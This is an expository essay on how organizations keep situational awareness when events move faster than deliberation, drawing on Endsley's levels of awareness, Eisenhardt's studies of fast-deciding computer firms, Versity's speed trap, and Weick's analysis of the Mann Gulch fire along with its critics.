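# How organizations keep situational awareness when events outpace deliberation

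## What does it mean for an organization to know what is going on?

Situational awareness is working knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Much of the early research on it, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, concerned fighter pilots. Researchers have since applied the idea to air traffic control, hospitals, power grids and emergency services. Organizations need this knowledge as much as pilots do, and they can lose it when a situation changes faster than their members can notice the changes, interpret them and talk them over. Computer manufacturers, wildland fire crews, market regulators and bank supervisors have all faced that problem, and AI companies face it now. (AI researchers also use the phrase for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is undergoing a test, which is a separate subject.)

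An organization that responds too late may have failed in any of three ways: nobody saw the signal, somebody saw it but nobody grasped what it meant, or people understood it well enough but did not act in time. These failures can look the same from outside, but they need different solutions, and better monitoring fixes only the first.

### Perceiving, comprehending, projecting

The standard definition comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who in 1988 divided situational awareness into three levels. Endsley and Jones (1997) applied the levels to combat in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force. At the first level, perceiving, a pilot notices other aircraft, mountains and warning lights. The second level, comprehending, is relating those things to one another and to one's own goals. For example, a commander infers from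 the arrangement of enemy aircraft what they are trying to do. At the third level, projecting, the commander works out how those aircraft will probably attack, and so gains time to choose a response. A novice can perceive as much as a veteran but comprehend far less of it.

The picture matters because experienced people spend little effort comparing options. Endsley and Jones cite a study in which tactical commanders made 95% of 183 decisions by recognizing what kind of situation they were in. Once they had classified it, they settled on a familiar response almost immediately. Someone who misclassifies the situation will carry out a well-practiced response to the wrong problem.

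A mistaken picture of events is also hard to correct. In 1944 German commanders discounted information about a possible invasion at Normandy and kept their forces arranged for a landing at Calais, because they believed that General Patton would lead the invasion. The Allies had encouraged that belief by inventing an army corps and faking its radio traffic.

### When each person holds a part

An organization has no single mind that combines perception, comprehension and projection. In Endsley and Jones's view, awareness exists only in individuals, and a team's awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness his or her job requires. If a co-pilot knows something that the pilot in command also needs but does not know, the crew's awareness is deficient, even though one of them has the information.

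The same thing can happen in an institution with thousands of employees. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI "did not have an adequate ability to know what it knew", according to the official findings quoted in PBS's *An Update John O'Neill and the 9/11 Commission*. Agents wrote records of their interviews and other investigative work, but the Bureau had no effective way to capture or share that knowledge.

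Telling everybody everything would not have solved this, because people would have had to search through irrelevant detail for the few items they needed. Endsley and Jones limit the need for sharing to the overlap, meaning the things that two or more people must both know to do their separate jobs. In a two-seat fighter, the pilot and the weapons officer must agree on where the target is relative to the aircraft, or they will release the weapons at the wrong moment. Each can ignore much of what the other is watching. A shared picture, in this sense, is an account of the situation that all the units that must act together hold in common, and it can be quite small.

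A shared picture can also be false. When two crew members hold different pictures, conversation tends to expose the difference, and they can find out who is right. Endsley and Jones consider it most dangerous when both hold the same wrong picture, because nothing prompts either of them to check. They may carry on until something external interrupts them, such as a proximity alarm for a mountain they did not expect on their route. Agreement in a meeting is therefore rather weak evidence that the participants have understood the situation.

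Sending people the same data does not guarantee that they will form the same picture. The US Navy and the US Air Force, for example, attach different meanings to the word "engage". Endsley and a colleague found that different aircraft maintenance teams interpreted the same information in quite different ways. The teams also passed on their decisions without giving reasons, and the team that had started the process often never learned how a decision turned out.

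Faster communication channels do not always improve awareness. Endsley and Jones describe experiments in which fire-rescue and police-tow teams handled a simulated emergency together. Teams with an audio intercom and two-way television had no better awareness, and performed no better, than teams with text messages or no link. Under time pressure, people concentrated on their own displays and neglected information from the other team. When each team combined a person with an automated system, more bandwidth made the remote team more aware of the information but made the team that held it less aware.

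Some researchers reject the premise that awareness exists only in people's heads. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* compares three positions, which locate it in the individual mind, in the things people interact with, or in the whole system of people and tools, and favors the last. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006) likewise treats awareness as something that binds the parts of a system together from moment to moment, and adds that full sharing is not always desirable, since the parts have different purposes. The two camps are close on that practical point, but differ more over where to look after a failure. The system view directs attention to logbooks, databases and displays, which suits the FBI case well, because the records existed but had no route to a reader. Yet a fact in a file is at most perceived, and a person or a tool still has to work out what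 it means. A later review, *State-of-Science*, does not favor any one model and recommends matching the model to the problem.

Every camp has trouble measuring situational awareness. In 2000 CNA, a US defense research organization, found no generally accepted, objective way to measure it in individuals or groups, though it thought estimates tailored to a particular situation were possible. Most judgments about what an organization knew therefore depend on reconstructing afterward who had which information and when.

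### Sensemaking comes before deciding

Sensemaking is the process by which people turn confusing events into an account, in words, that they can act on. This follows the usual academic definition, from *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005). Working out what is happening in this way is distinct from deciding what to do about it.

The organizational theorist Karl Weick studied the Mann Gulch fire, which killed 13 men in Montana in 1949. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) argued that organizations can be good at making decisions and still falter because they have failed to make sense of their situation. Until people have some sense of what they are facing, he wrote, "there is nothing to decide". Decision-making deals in clear questions and tries to remove ignorance, while sensemaking starts from vague questions and tries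 to reduce confusion through answers that people negotiate with one another. One more fact may resolve ignorance, but it may not help a confused group, which can have plenty of facts already.

In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, who analyzed the case, concluded that it was a mistake to ask why the pilots "decided" to fire. He asked instead what the situation had meant to them, and came to the disturbing view that he could have made the same error (Weick, 2020, *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*). The pilots had detected the helicopters and acted without delay, but they misinterpreted what they saw, so a quicker decision would not have helped.

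Weick also describes a persistent bias toward interpretations of events that disturb people's existing beliefs as little as possible. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, people at NASA had come to treat anomalies as an acceptable and routine part of shuttle performance. They had the evidence, but it had become so familiar that it no longer meant anything to them. Weick advises relying on past experience while also doubting it, which is hard for a busy organization to do.

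### High-velocity environments

All of this is harder when conditions change quickly. Bourgeois and Eisenhardt (1988), in *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments*, studied four microcomputer firms in an industry where opportunities opened and shut quickly and a serious error could put a company out of business. They called such a setting a high-velocity environment. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) credits the earlier paper with defining it as one where demand, competition and technology change so rapidly and discontinuously that information is often inaccurate, unavailable or obsolete.

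The word "discontinuously" matters because change can be fast and still predictable. A bank balance that grows at a fixed rate of interest may grow quickly, but last month's statement is enough to calculate today's figure. In a high-velocity environment, the old figure may be no guide to the current one. Managers therefore want real-time information, meaning reports that arrive with little or no delay after the event.

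Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable models, work in this kind of environment and add two complications. They run agents, AI models that use tools and computers to carry out a task over many steps, often faster than a person can follow. They also hold unreleased models that may be in use inside the company, so outsiders who study the public models are looking at an earlier state of affairs.

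### The four parts of lag

Lag is the time between an event and the response to it. It includes the time needed to detect the event, interpret it, decide what to do and act. These four steps correspond roughly to the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe combat. Endsley and Jones point out that situational awareness covers the first half of that loop.

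Research on fast organizations often measures only part of the time they take to respond to an event. Eisenhardt timed decisions from the first deliberate action, such as scheduling a meeting, until executives committed themselves to a course. That is a sensible way to study decisions, but it leaves out the months before anyone noticed the problem and the months needed to carry the decision out, so a firm could be fast by this measure and still respond late.

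An invented example shows how much the omitted parts can matter. Suppose a regulator tracks an activity that doubles every *d* months, and the latest report is *l* months old when it arrives. If growth has been steady, the current value is the reported value multiplied by 2^(*l*/*d*). If the activity doubles every four months and the report is six months old, the multiplier is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so a reported count of 1,000 means a current count of about 2,800.

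If the regulator's staff take one month to interpret the report, two months to decide on a rule and one month to put it into force, the rule takes effect ten months after the count.

| Change to the process | Total lag | Activity when the rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | about 5,700 |
| Decide instantly | 8 months | 4,000 |
| Halve the age of the report | 7 months | about 3,400 |

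Even if a regulator decided instantly, its rule would apply to four times as much activity as the report described. Saving a month has the same value at either stage, but faster decisions can save at most two months, while faster detection can save up to six.

The calculation assumes steady growth, and the doubling time is itself an estimate, usually drawn from the same old reports. For a six-month-old report, the multiplier would be 4 if the true doubling time were three months, and 2 if it were six months. If growth had stopped the day after the count, no correction would be needed. The formula gives a rough sense of how misleading an old number can be, but it cannot replace a new one, especially where change comes in jumps.

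In real organizations the four parts also affect one another. During the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition cut the cycle for producing its air plan from weeks to 72 hours. Endsley and Jones call this a major feat, but they observe that conditions can still change while a central staff is gathering data, writing the plan and briefing everyone on it. Speeding up detection may also simply shift the delay to interpretation, because somebody has to read the reports. The coalition's command center could handle more than 700,000 phone calls and 152,000 messages a day, and Endsley and Jones judged that the volume of data already exceeded what people could sort and absorb.

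### Why deliberation takes time

Deliberation takes up much of the time spent interpreting and deciding, so it is an obvious thing to cut. The earlier research that Eisenhardt reviewed held that extensive analysis, wide participation and conflict all slow decisions, though her own study of eight firms challenged parts of it. In one earlier study of 25 major decisions, disagreements interrupted and delayed the process. Another, of British organizations, found that opposition from powerful factions had the same effect.

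But the slow parts are useful because checking is the main defense against a shared picture that is wrong. Endsley and Jones describe tests in which the effective teams stopped at each step to confirm that every member saw the situation the same way, and questioned their own assumptions as a group. In the ineffective teams, people went along with the prevailing view and kept contradictory information to themselves.

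Dissent also matters because the person with the right information may not be the person with authority. Early research on B-52 bomber crews found that the pilot's opinion carried the most weight even when it was wrong, while crews tended to neglect the views of gunners and navigators even when those views were right. Such a crew can settle a question very quickly, but it does so by ignoring some of what its members have observed.

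A decision also needs legitimacy, because it has no effect until other people carry it out. They may refuse if they do not understand it or no longer accept the person giving the order, as the crew did at Mann Gulch when they ignored a command that would probably have saved them. Consulting people first delays the decision but can make it faster to carry out. Legitimacy matters even more for governments, which also have to justify their orders to people who never agreed to follow them.

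Organizations can do some of their deliberating before it is urgent. According to research that Endsley and Jones review, effective aircrews use quiet periods to plan for contingencies. One study found that better crews talked less than poor ones, most likely because they already shared an understanding of the situation and one another's roles. Planning ahead only works for emergencies that somebody has imagined, so in all others an organization has to think while events are moving. Bourgeois and Eisenhardt found that the successful firms among the four they studied made major decisions both carefully and quickly, which they described as a paradox.

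## How did companies in fast-changing industries decide quickly?

Eisenhardt studied eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985 to explain how a firm could decide both carefully and quickly. Demand was growing at double-digit rates, IBM was entering the market, and new memory chips, processor designs and operating systems kept changing what a firm could build. Delay could ruin a firm. Gavilan Computer raised $31 million and had a technical lead, but it lost that lead through delays and indecision and filed for bankruptcy in October 1984.

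Eisenhardt found that the fast teams often used more information than the slow ones and considered more options, contrary to the earlier view that thorough analysis slows a team down. The fast teams saved time mainly by keeping the analysis of each option brief and by not waiting for everyone to agree.

### Eight firms and ten decisions

The firms, all given pseudonyms, had 50 to 500 employees. Eisenhardt and her colleagues interviewed every member of each top management team, 53 people in all, usually for 90 minutes to two hours. They asked each chief executive to name several major decisions, then picked one (two at Triumph and Omicron) that had high stakes, involved many parts of the firm and was typical of how the firm decided. They then asked every executive specific questions about it, such as when the issue first came up and what he or she did. Eisenhardt combined the answers into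 a timeline for each decision.

| Firm | Decision | Months | Options considered | Operations meetings per week | Counselors to the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | Form an alliance or go public? | 3 | 4, at once | 3 | Two, experienced |
| Forefront | Develop a new product? | 2 | 3, at once | 2 | One, experienced |
| Promise | Change strategy? | 4 | 3, at once | 2 | One, experienced |
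| Triumph | Change strategy? | 1.5 | 4, at once | 3 | One, experienced |
| Triumph | What should the next product be? | 1.5 | 2, at once | 3 | One, experienced |
| Omicron | Change strategy? | 12 | 2, at once | 2 | Two, inexperienced |
| Omicron | Which new strategy? | 6 | 2, at once | 2 | Two, inexperienced |
| Neutron | Form an alliance? | 12 | 2, in turn | 1 | None |
| Alpha | Develop an IBM-compatible product? | 12 | 2, in turn | 1 | None |
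| Presidential | Develop a new product? | 18 | 2, in turn | 0 | None |

The five decisions in the fast firms took 2.4 months on average, and the five in the slow firms took 12. The paper's text gives 2.8 and 14 months, which do not match its table. These durations depend on memory, but the executives at each firm largely agreed about when a decision began and ended and how they had made it. They disagreed mostly about one another's motives. A more serious limitation is that Eisenhardt derived her conclusions from these eight firms, so she cannot also use them to test those conclusions.

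### Current figures instead of long-range forecasts

Zap's executives claimed to measure everything. They checked bookings daily and engineering schedules weekly, and each month they reviewed revenue per employee, margins, order backlog, scrap, cash and inventory. At Triumph, the new chief executive's first hire was a database manager to track product development. Every Monday began with a four-hour meeting about that week's sales, engineering schedules and releases, and nobody traveled on Mondays. To avoid sudden bad news, the firm also held regular round tables where lower-level employees spoke to senior executives.

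The slow firms had much less information to work with. Omicron's chief executive used no numerical targets and told Eisenhardt that his goals were subjective. His team spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. Presidential had no regular operations meetings and no finance chief, and one vice president described its style as management by "rambling conversation".

Eisenhardt's conclusion that real-time information speeds decisions but forecasts do not seems a little too neat, because Zap used forecasts too. Its finance chief ran a simple computer model of the company every week with current figures, and the alliance decision began when the model projected a cash shortage. As a result, Zap's executives saw the shortage coming, understood that they needed money, and had settled on a response three months later.

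The most obvious benefit of such figures is early warning. Eisenhardt also suggests that watching them constantly trains managers' intuition, since people learn to recognize patterns through repeated exposure. Zap's chief executive was the least experienced of the eight, yet he was the one colleagues most strongly described as intuitive. A team that reviews the numbers together every week also practices responding together. But the meetings alone cannot explain the difference. Omicron held as many each week as Forefront and Promise did, but nobody there mentioned regular measures to review.

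### Comparing several options at once

When Zap needed cash, its executives looked at an alliance, a public offering, bank loans and more venture capital at the same time. They also negotiated with several possible partners. When their first choice withdrew, the president quickly made a deal with the second. Zap also had a line of credit and was ready to go public if that deal failed. Presidential, by contrast, spent nine months on a single product idea. Its executives had no alternative ready when the idea fell through, and searching for one delayed the decision by five more months.

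The fast teams considered many options briefly, whereas Alpha and Presidential each spent nine months working on one. Considering more options can save time because an option is hard to judge in isolation, and because people who are pursuing several are less attached to any of them and drop a bad one sooner. Executives at Promise even proposed options they did not support, to get them discussed.

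Omicron again fits Eisenhardt's explanation poorly. Its team compared two options at once in both of its decisions and was still slow, so comparing options side by side is not enough to make a team decide quickly.

### Experienced advisers and powerful bosses

Eisenhardt did not find that firms with a dominant boss decided fastest. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on a proposal for most of a year while doing the rest of his job, and the whole team opposed it when he presented it. With the annual meeting less than a month away, he then forced through another product that nobody had seriously analyzed.

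The chief executives of the fast firms consulted their whole team but relied most on one or two experienced people, whom Eisenhardt called counselors. Zap's two counselors had 20 and 15 years in the industry. Triumph's new chief executive found nobody suitable on his team, so he hired a 55-year-old consultant he had known for about 15 years, who had headed two companies. Among the slow firms, Omicron had counselors aged 32 and 33 with little management experience, and Presidential had none.

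An experienced adviser can say quickly whether an idea resembles something that has failed before. Many of these advisers had also achieved what they wanted from their careers, so a chief executive could be open with them. They sometimes also noticed events that called for a decision. Forefront's decision began when its counselor, the head of sales, told the chief executive that a major competitor had entered the market.

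Concentrated power may also reduce what a leader finds out. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, found that the four firms with the most dominant chief executives also had the most politics, meaning covert tactics. For example, executives under an autocratic boss formed secret alliances against him, while he withheld information. These firms tended to perform poorly. The result is not independent support for the later study, because six of the eight firms appear in both. Politics also doesn't fully explain slowness, since Omicron had relatively little of it.

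### Settling disagreements without full consensus

A team's speed depended on how it ended arguments and had no clear relation to the amount of conflict in the team. All four fast teams used a procedure that one executive called "consensus with qualification". Everyone discussed the question and tried to agree. If they could not, the chief executive decided, often with the head of the department most affected.

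At Forefront, executives disagreed about a new product. Some feared it would take engineers away from a more innovative one, others thought the firm needed it to answer a competitor, and a third group wanted to extend an existing product. After a series of meetings the chief executive decided, though several colleagues still disagreed. This way of deciding worked partly because most executives cared more about being heard than about having the final say outside their own area. It also let open disagreement give the group some protection against a false shared picture, while limiting how long the disagreement could last.

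At Presidential, where the team insisted on consensus, everyone effectively had a veto. The argument went on for about a year and ended only when several opponents left the firm. Omicron also waited about a year for agreement, which came after its head of marketing left. The board demanded an answer on Omicron's next decision, so the chief executive stopped the consensus meetings and chose an idea he had never discussed within the firm. Eisenhardt therefore sees hasty, poorly examined choices as typical of slow teams, which make them after long delays.

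### Working out the details before deciding

Triumph and Omicron make the clearest comparison because executives at both firms considered whether they needed a new strategy. In six weeks, Triumph's executives chose a new direction, settled the specifications of a new product, scheduled three product releases and rewrote the budget for the whole firm. They also planned to sell the firm's technology in the worst case. Omicron's executives spent a year deciding whether to change strategy, without seriously considering what the new one might be, and then six months choosing it. They had still not changed the firm's budgets or engineering priorities when the research ended, so their lag was longer than the 18 months they spent deciding.

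Linking decisions in this way saves time because drawing up a budget soon shows whether an option is feasible. Eisenhardt thinks linking decisions also reduces anxiety, which is a major cause of delay when the stakes are high and the facts uncertain. One Omicron executive admitted that the team had learned nothing more by waiting. The fast firms did this without elaborate planning systems. Promise, for instance, summarized its strategy in three pages.

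The comparison is not perfectly fair, because Triumph's decision began when a new chief executive arrived. New leaders may find it easier to change things, whatever methods they use. Omicron seems to have sped up after it replaced its chief executive with one who paid more attention to the numbers.

### Did the fast firms know more?

The fast firms did better commercially. Zap's sales were growing 25% to 100% per quarter. Triumph had been losing money, but in the year after the study its sales rose by half and it broke even. Over the same period, Presidential's sales fell 30% and Neutron went bankrupt. Eisenhardt calls this evidence tenuous, since many things affect a firm's performance. She also warns that snap decisions by an impulsive leader might lead to fatal errors.

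She did not measure whether the managers' beliefs were accurate. She judged performance by sales, profits and the executives' own opinions of their decisions. A firm can misjudge its competitors and still prosper in a growing market, or run out of money despite being well informed. The study is therefore good evidence about how teams interpreted events and decided faster, but weaker evidence about situational awareness. The examples of Zap's cash model and Forefront's head of sales do show that particular warnings reached the people who could act on them.

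### How much structure helps?

Firms in fast-changing industries have to keep changing even after a good decision. *The Art of Continuous Change* (Brown and Eisenhardt, 1997) compared how more and less successful computer firms developed products. The successful ones combined a few strict rules with a lot of communication and freedom in design work, which the paper calls semistructures. A heavily structured process could produce similar products quickly and without errors, but it could not adjust to a new kind of product. People at firms with few rules, priorities or formal roles enjoyed the excitement, but they wasted a lot of time and their products were late.

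The successful firms also avoided betting on a single plan. They used cheap ways of learning about the future, such as experimental products and alliances, and they moved from one project to the next at a regular rhythm. Changing on a schedule, known as time pacing, limits lag. If a firm reviews its direction every six months, no assumption goes unexamined for longer than that, and a change in the market waits three months on average for the next review. A firm that reviews its direction only when something forces it to has no such limit. But a scheduled date is not enough by itself, since Alpha's annual meeting produced a decision that nobody had prepared.

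*Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules* (Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham, 2009) used a computer simulation to study how many rules a firm needs. In the model, business opportunities arrive at random, and each one is a string of ten ones and zeros. Each of the firm's rules fixes its action at some of the ten positions and leaves the others open. The number of fixed positions is the amount of structure. At each open position the program picks a one or a zero at random, which represents improvisation. If enough of the ten actions match the opportunity, the firm captures it and collects its value. The firm has limited attention, and an improvised action uses more of it than an action that follows a rule. Each run lasted 200 steps, and the researchers averaged 30 or 50 runs for each setting.

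In the basic version, firms did best with about three fixed positions out of ten. Performance fell on both sides of that point, but it fell much more steeply when there was too little structure. The researchers then varied the environment in four ways:

| What increased | Effect on performance | Effect on the best amount of structure |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity (how often opportunities arrive) | Higher | None |
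| Complexity (how many features the firm must get right) | Lower | None |
| Ambiguity (how many features the firm misperceives) | Lower at its best | Same optimum, but a wider range works about as well |
| Unpredictability (how little pattern there is) | Lower | Less structure, within a narrow range |

Rules lost their value when opportunities stopped resembling one another, because the firm could no longer fit its rules to a pattern. A faster environment alone did not call for fewer rules. Even when opportunities had little in common, improvisation was slow and full of mistakes, so only a narrow range of structures worked at all well.

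Davis and colleagues summarize the result in a formula for performance, ln(*ux*)/(*ux*), where *x* is the amount of structure and *u* is unpredictability. Performance peaks when *ux* equals *e*, about 2.7, so the best amount of structure, *e*/*u*, falls as unpredictability rises. If *u* is 1, a firm with one of its ten positions fixed scores zero, while a firm with all ten fixed still gets about 63% of the maximum. They offer the formula as an aid to understanding and did not derive it from the simulation. They chose its form partly because it gives this lopsided shape.

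The practical advice from the simulation is that too much structure is safer than too little. This advice depends on the assumption that every rule suits at least some opportunities, so the model leaves out rules that have become useless. The model also assumes that rules save attention, which favors structure from the start. The result for ambiguity is perhaps more relevant to situational awareness. When the simulated firm misperceived a fifth of the opportunities' features, no amount of structure could raise its performance to that of a firm that saw everything correctly.

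Davis and colleagues also point out that Eisenhardt's "high velocity" combined speed, unpredictability and ambiguity. Her eight firms faced all three at once, so we cannot tell from their experience which one made the fast teams' methods useful.

### When is speed an advantage?

Later researchers tested the link between speed and performance at other firms, with mixed results. In 1991, Judge and Miller confirmed that teams that considered many options at once decided faster in every kind of industry they examined. Faster decisions went with better performance only in high-velocity environments, so their results support Eisenhardt but limit how far her conclusions apply.

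Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that fast decisions predicted later growth and profit. Because the performance came after the decisions, this is better evidence than the eight cases that speed contributes to success and isn't just a result of it. A third factor, such as the chief executive's talent, could still explain both. In an earlier study of 151 firms, *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making*, Wally and Baum (1994) found that firms decided faster when their chief executives had greater cognitive ability, relied more on intuition, tolerated more risk and were more inclined to act. A firm that copied Zap's meetings might therefore not get the same results without a similar leader.

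The most informative test separates changeable environments from those that are also unforgiving. Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast*, asked two senior managers at each of 117 British firms about the same recent decision. One described how, and how quickly, the team had made it, and the other rated how good it had turned out to be, so one person's general opinion of the decision could not create the link between speed and quality.

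Decision speed had no significant effect on average. In unpredictable industries with plenty of resources and room to grow, faster decisions were better. In equally unpredictable but hostile industries, where one mistake could ruin a firm, faster decisions were worse. Shepherd and colleagues explain that a firm with ample resources can correct a bad decision, while a firm in a hostile market often can't. They also found that teams that gathered and analyzed more information made better decisions, which fits what Eisenhardt saw at Zap and Triumph.

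The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot establish cause and effect, and its measure of quality is still a manager's opinion afterward. But it suggests why earlier results conflict. Demand for microcomputers was growing rapidly in 1984, which probably made that industry one of those where deciding quickly helps most. Shepherd and colleagues also cite research by Forbes in which new firms that decided quickly were less likely to survive. Before copying the fast firms, an organization should therefore ask whether it could reverse a mistake.

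### The speed trap

All these studies treat the need for speed as something the market imposes. Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002), in *The speed trap*, argue that a company can also create it. They directly observed an Internet start-up, which eventually went bankrupt, for 19 months. The faster it moved, the more pressure it felt to move faster still. People inside a company find it hard to distinguish such pressure from the demands of the market.

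The company was very probably Versity.com, which Perlow also observed for 19 months, according to the Harvard Gazette's *In business, silence is not golden* (2003). Four University of Michigan students started it in 1999 to publish free lecture notes online. Within a few months they had $875,000 from early investors and relatives, and then venture capital brought professional managers and a move to Silicon Valley. Versity, which was worth $125 million at its height, bought a competitor and was then bought by another company, which moved it to San Diego and filed for bankruptcy three months later. Each of these steps created more decisions that had to be made quickly.

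People at Versity kept their doubts to themselves, partly to protect their relationships and partly because speaking up seemed likely to slow the company down. The chief executive never fully explained his worries about the competition, or about the ethics of selling advertising around other people's lectures. The founders never voiced their growing suspicion of his reasons for selling the company. At Zap and Forefront, by contrast, executives argued openly before the chief executive decided. Versity's leaders saved the time an argument would have taken, but they decided without knowing what their colleagues knew.

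Perlow does not blame the silence alone, since the dot-com bubble burst at about the same time. Studying a single company also cannot establish how common the trap is. But Perlow was present while the decisions were being made, so this study depends less on hindsight than Eisenhardt's. Everybody at Versity talked to Perlow, who heard the concerns that the managers kept from one another. Even so, Perlow recognized how destructive the silence had been only when rereading the interviews later.

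## Why did trained crews stop understanding the crisis they were in?

Versity's managers had months to tell one another what they knew, but a crew fighting a wildfire may have only minutes. Nearly all of the 13 men who died in the Mann Gulch fire on August 5, 1949, were smokejumpers, US Forest Service firefighters who parachute into remote country. Weick's explanation of why they ignored their foreman's order has shaped how researchers think about organizations in a crisis, although some of his evidence has not held up well.

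### The fire at Mann Gulch

Lightning had probably started the fire the day before. On August 5 the temperature was 97°F, and the fire danger rating was 74 out of 100, which meant "explosive potential". But the fire was still smaller than 100 acres, and spotters on the aircraft judged it a "ten o'clock fire", the smokejumpers' term for one the crew would have under control by ten the next morning.

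As Weick recounts, 15 men jumped at 4:10 p.m. The parachute on their radio failed to open, and the impact destroyed the radio. The men met Jim Harrison, a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours. They collected their supplies, ate, and at about 5:10 started along the south side of the gulch to surround the fire.

The foreman, Wagner Dodge, had scouted ahead with Harrison and feared that the thick forest there might be a "death trap". He told his second in command, William Hellman, to take the men across to the north side and march them toward the river. Dodge and Harrison stopped for a quick meal, and Dodge caught up with the crew at 5:40.

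Soon afterward, he saw that the fire had jumped the gulch and was burning 200 yards ahead of them. He turned the crew around and led them up toward the ridge, on a slope that rose 76 feet for every 100 feet of horizontal distance. Flames 30 feet high came through the tall grass behind them at 610 feet a minute, about seven miles an hour, and were gaining on the men.

Dodge yelled at them to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in the grass in front of them and told everyone to lie down in the ashes, where the main fire would have nothing left to burn. Hellman seems to have answered, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here." Dodge survived in the ashes. Two smokejumpers, Sallee and Rumsey, escaped through a crevice in the ridge. Everyone else died, including Hellman, who got over the ridge with terrible burns. The heat stopped Harrison's watch at 5:56, 16 minutes after Dodge had rejoined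 the crew.

Dodge detected the danger, understood it and acted in time to save himself. The others also acted quickly, by running, but did not understand how a second fire could help them.

### How the crew came apart

In Weick's account, the men expected a routine fire and kept explaining away whatever did not fit that expectation. The flames looked intense, but the foreman, Dodge, had stopped to eat and crew member David Navon was taking photographs, so the men reasoned that the fire could hardly be serious. When Dodge turned the line around, only he had seen the fire ahead, and the others did not know why they were suddenly walking away from the river. By the time he lit a fire on what looked like their only escape route, they understood too little of what was happening for this to seem sensible.

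The men were also losing their role structure, meaning who did what and who reported to whom. A foreman normally walked at the front, picked the trail and watched for ways out. The second in command walked at the back, repeated orders and checked that everyone understood them. When Dodge sent Hellman off with the crew, Hellman had to lead, and nobody did his usual job at the back. The gaps between the men widened, and Navon tried to take over. In Weick's view, the order to drop tools then did more damage, because men who throw away their tools may wonder whether they are still firefighters. Without a crew, Dodge was no longer anyone's boss, and Sallee recalled thinking that Dodge must have "gone nuts".

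The men's loss of understanding and their breakup as a crew fed each other. They had spread out, and the noise made it hard to talk, so they could not check their impressions with one another and understood less. The less they understood, the more arbitrary Dodge's orders seemed, and the less reason they had to act as a crew. Weick calls the result a cosmology episode, in which people lose both their sense of what is happening and their means of rebuilding it. He also adopts Freud's idea that groups panic because they have broken up, not the other way around. The experience of Sallee and Rumsey, who stayed together, fits that idea. When Rumsey collapsed into a bush that was about to burn, Sallee stood beside him until he got up.

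Weick describes the process as a loop that amplifies any change. Less structure leads to less shared meaning, which leads to still less structure. The decline stops only if a loss of one makes people build up the other. People who notice that they are confused could take this as a signal to move closer together, find the person in charge and ask questions. Someone who has lost contact with the group could try harder to work out what is happening, then use that understanding to reorganize.

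The crew was vulnerable before it reached the gulch. Smokejumper crews changed constantly, and men could clear a fire line side by side without knowing one another well. According to research in the USDA Forest Service's *Findings From the Wildland Firefighters Human Factors Workshop*, fire crews take about six weeks to become cohesive and are more prone to accidents until then. In a later analysis for the USDA Forest Service, Weick adds that the men had set out with almost no briefing. Some knew Dodge had used the words "death trap", but he had not said whether they were marching toward the river to escape.

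### Problems with the evidence

Weick took his facts from a single book, Norman Maclean's *Young Men and Fire* (1992). Maclean was a careful investigator who had once been a Forest Service firefighter. He took Sallee and Rumsey back to the gulch and worked with two mathematicians who ran fire-spread models in reverse to reconstruct the last 16 minutes. But he began gathering documents only in 1976, long after Dodge had died. The survivors remembered the most dangerous minutes less accurately than what came after. The time of the deaths is also uncertain, because another recovered watch read 5:42 and a member of the official inquiry had persuaded three witnesses to change their testimony about the time.

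Nobody could ask the 13 dead men what they were thinking, so most statements about the crew's beliefs are inferences. Thomas Basbøll, a persistent critic of Weick, argues that some of them contradict the book they came from. In *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), he points out that smokejumpers called every fire they jumped on a ten o'clock fire. The Forest Service had followed a "10:00 a.m. policy" since the 1930s, so the phrase expressed an attitude and an official goal more than a judgment about this fire. After about an hour in the gulch, the crew also gave up hope of finishing by morning. In Basbøll's view, the terrain hid the fire from the men when it turned deadly, so they did not ignore clues about it.

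*Sensemaking Revisited* (Holt and Cornelissen, 2014) reports other discrepancies that Basbøll had found. Maclean did not describe the crew as panicking, and in his account some of the men dropped their tools well before Dodge told them to.

These objections seriously weaken Weick's explanation. If the men had already revised their estimate, a stubborn belief in a routine fire cannot be the main reason they died. If some of them had already dropped their tools, the order to do so cannot have affected their identity quite as he describes. Running is also poor evidence of panic, since two of the three survivors ran. Weick's claim about what the crew first expected is better supported, because the spotters did make that estimate for this fire. And the passage Basbøll quotes from Maclean concerns how long the job would take, and people can give up on a deadline without realizing that their lives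 are in danger.

Basbøll also objects to where Weick places the blame. Weick writes of "multiple failures of leadership", mainly because Dodge had not built his team in advance. He allows that the cause may have been poor training, or that even the best leaders can struggle when a structure breaks down. In *Error and Blame, part 3* (2015), Basbøll answers that studies of this kind find fault with the men on the hillside and ignore the officials whose policy put them there. This is a fair criticism of the method, since someone who studies only a crew's last hours will find only causes present in those hours.

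Hindsight is another problem. Holt and Cornelissen think Weick selected events that led to useful lessons, whereas Maclean accepted gaps in the tragedy he told. A supper and a few photographs look ominous only to someone who knows how the day ended. Smokejumpers must have eaten supper at many fires they went on to put out, but nobody has written about those meals.

The part of Weick's analysis that survives depends less on what the men privately believed. Dodge knew something the others did not and had no time to explain it. They had little reason to trust a strange order from a man they barely knew. For an important part of the march, nobody was making sure that orders reached everyone. The official inquiry concluded that the men would have lived if they had followed Dodge into his fire, but many people judged the inquiry inadequate, and the Forest Service had an interest in its findings.

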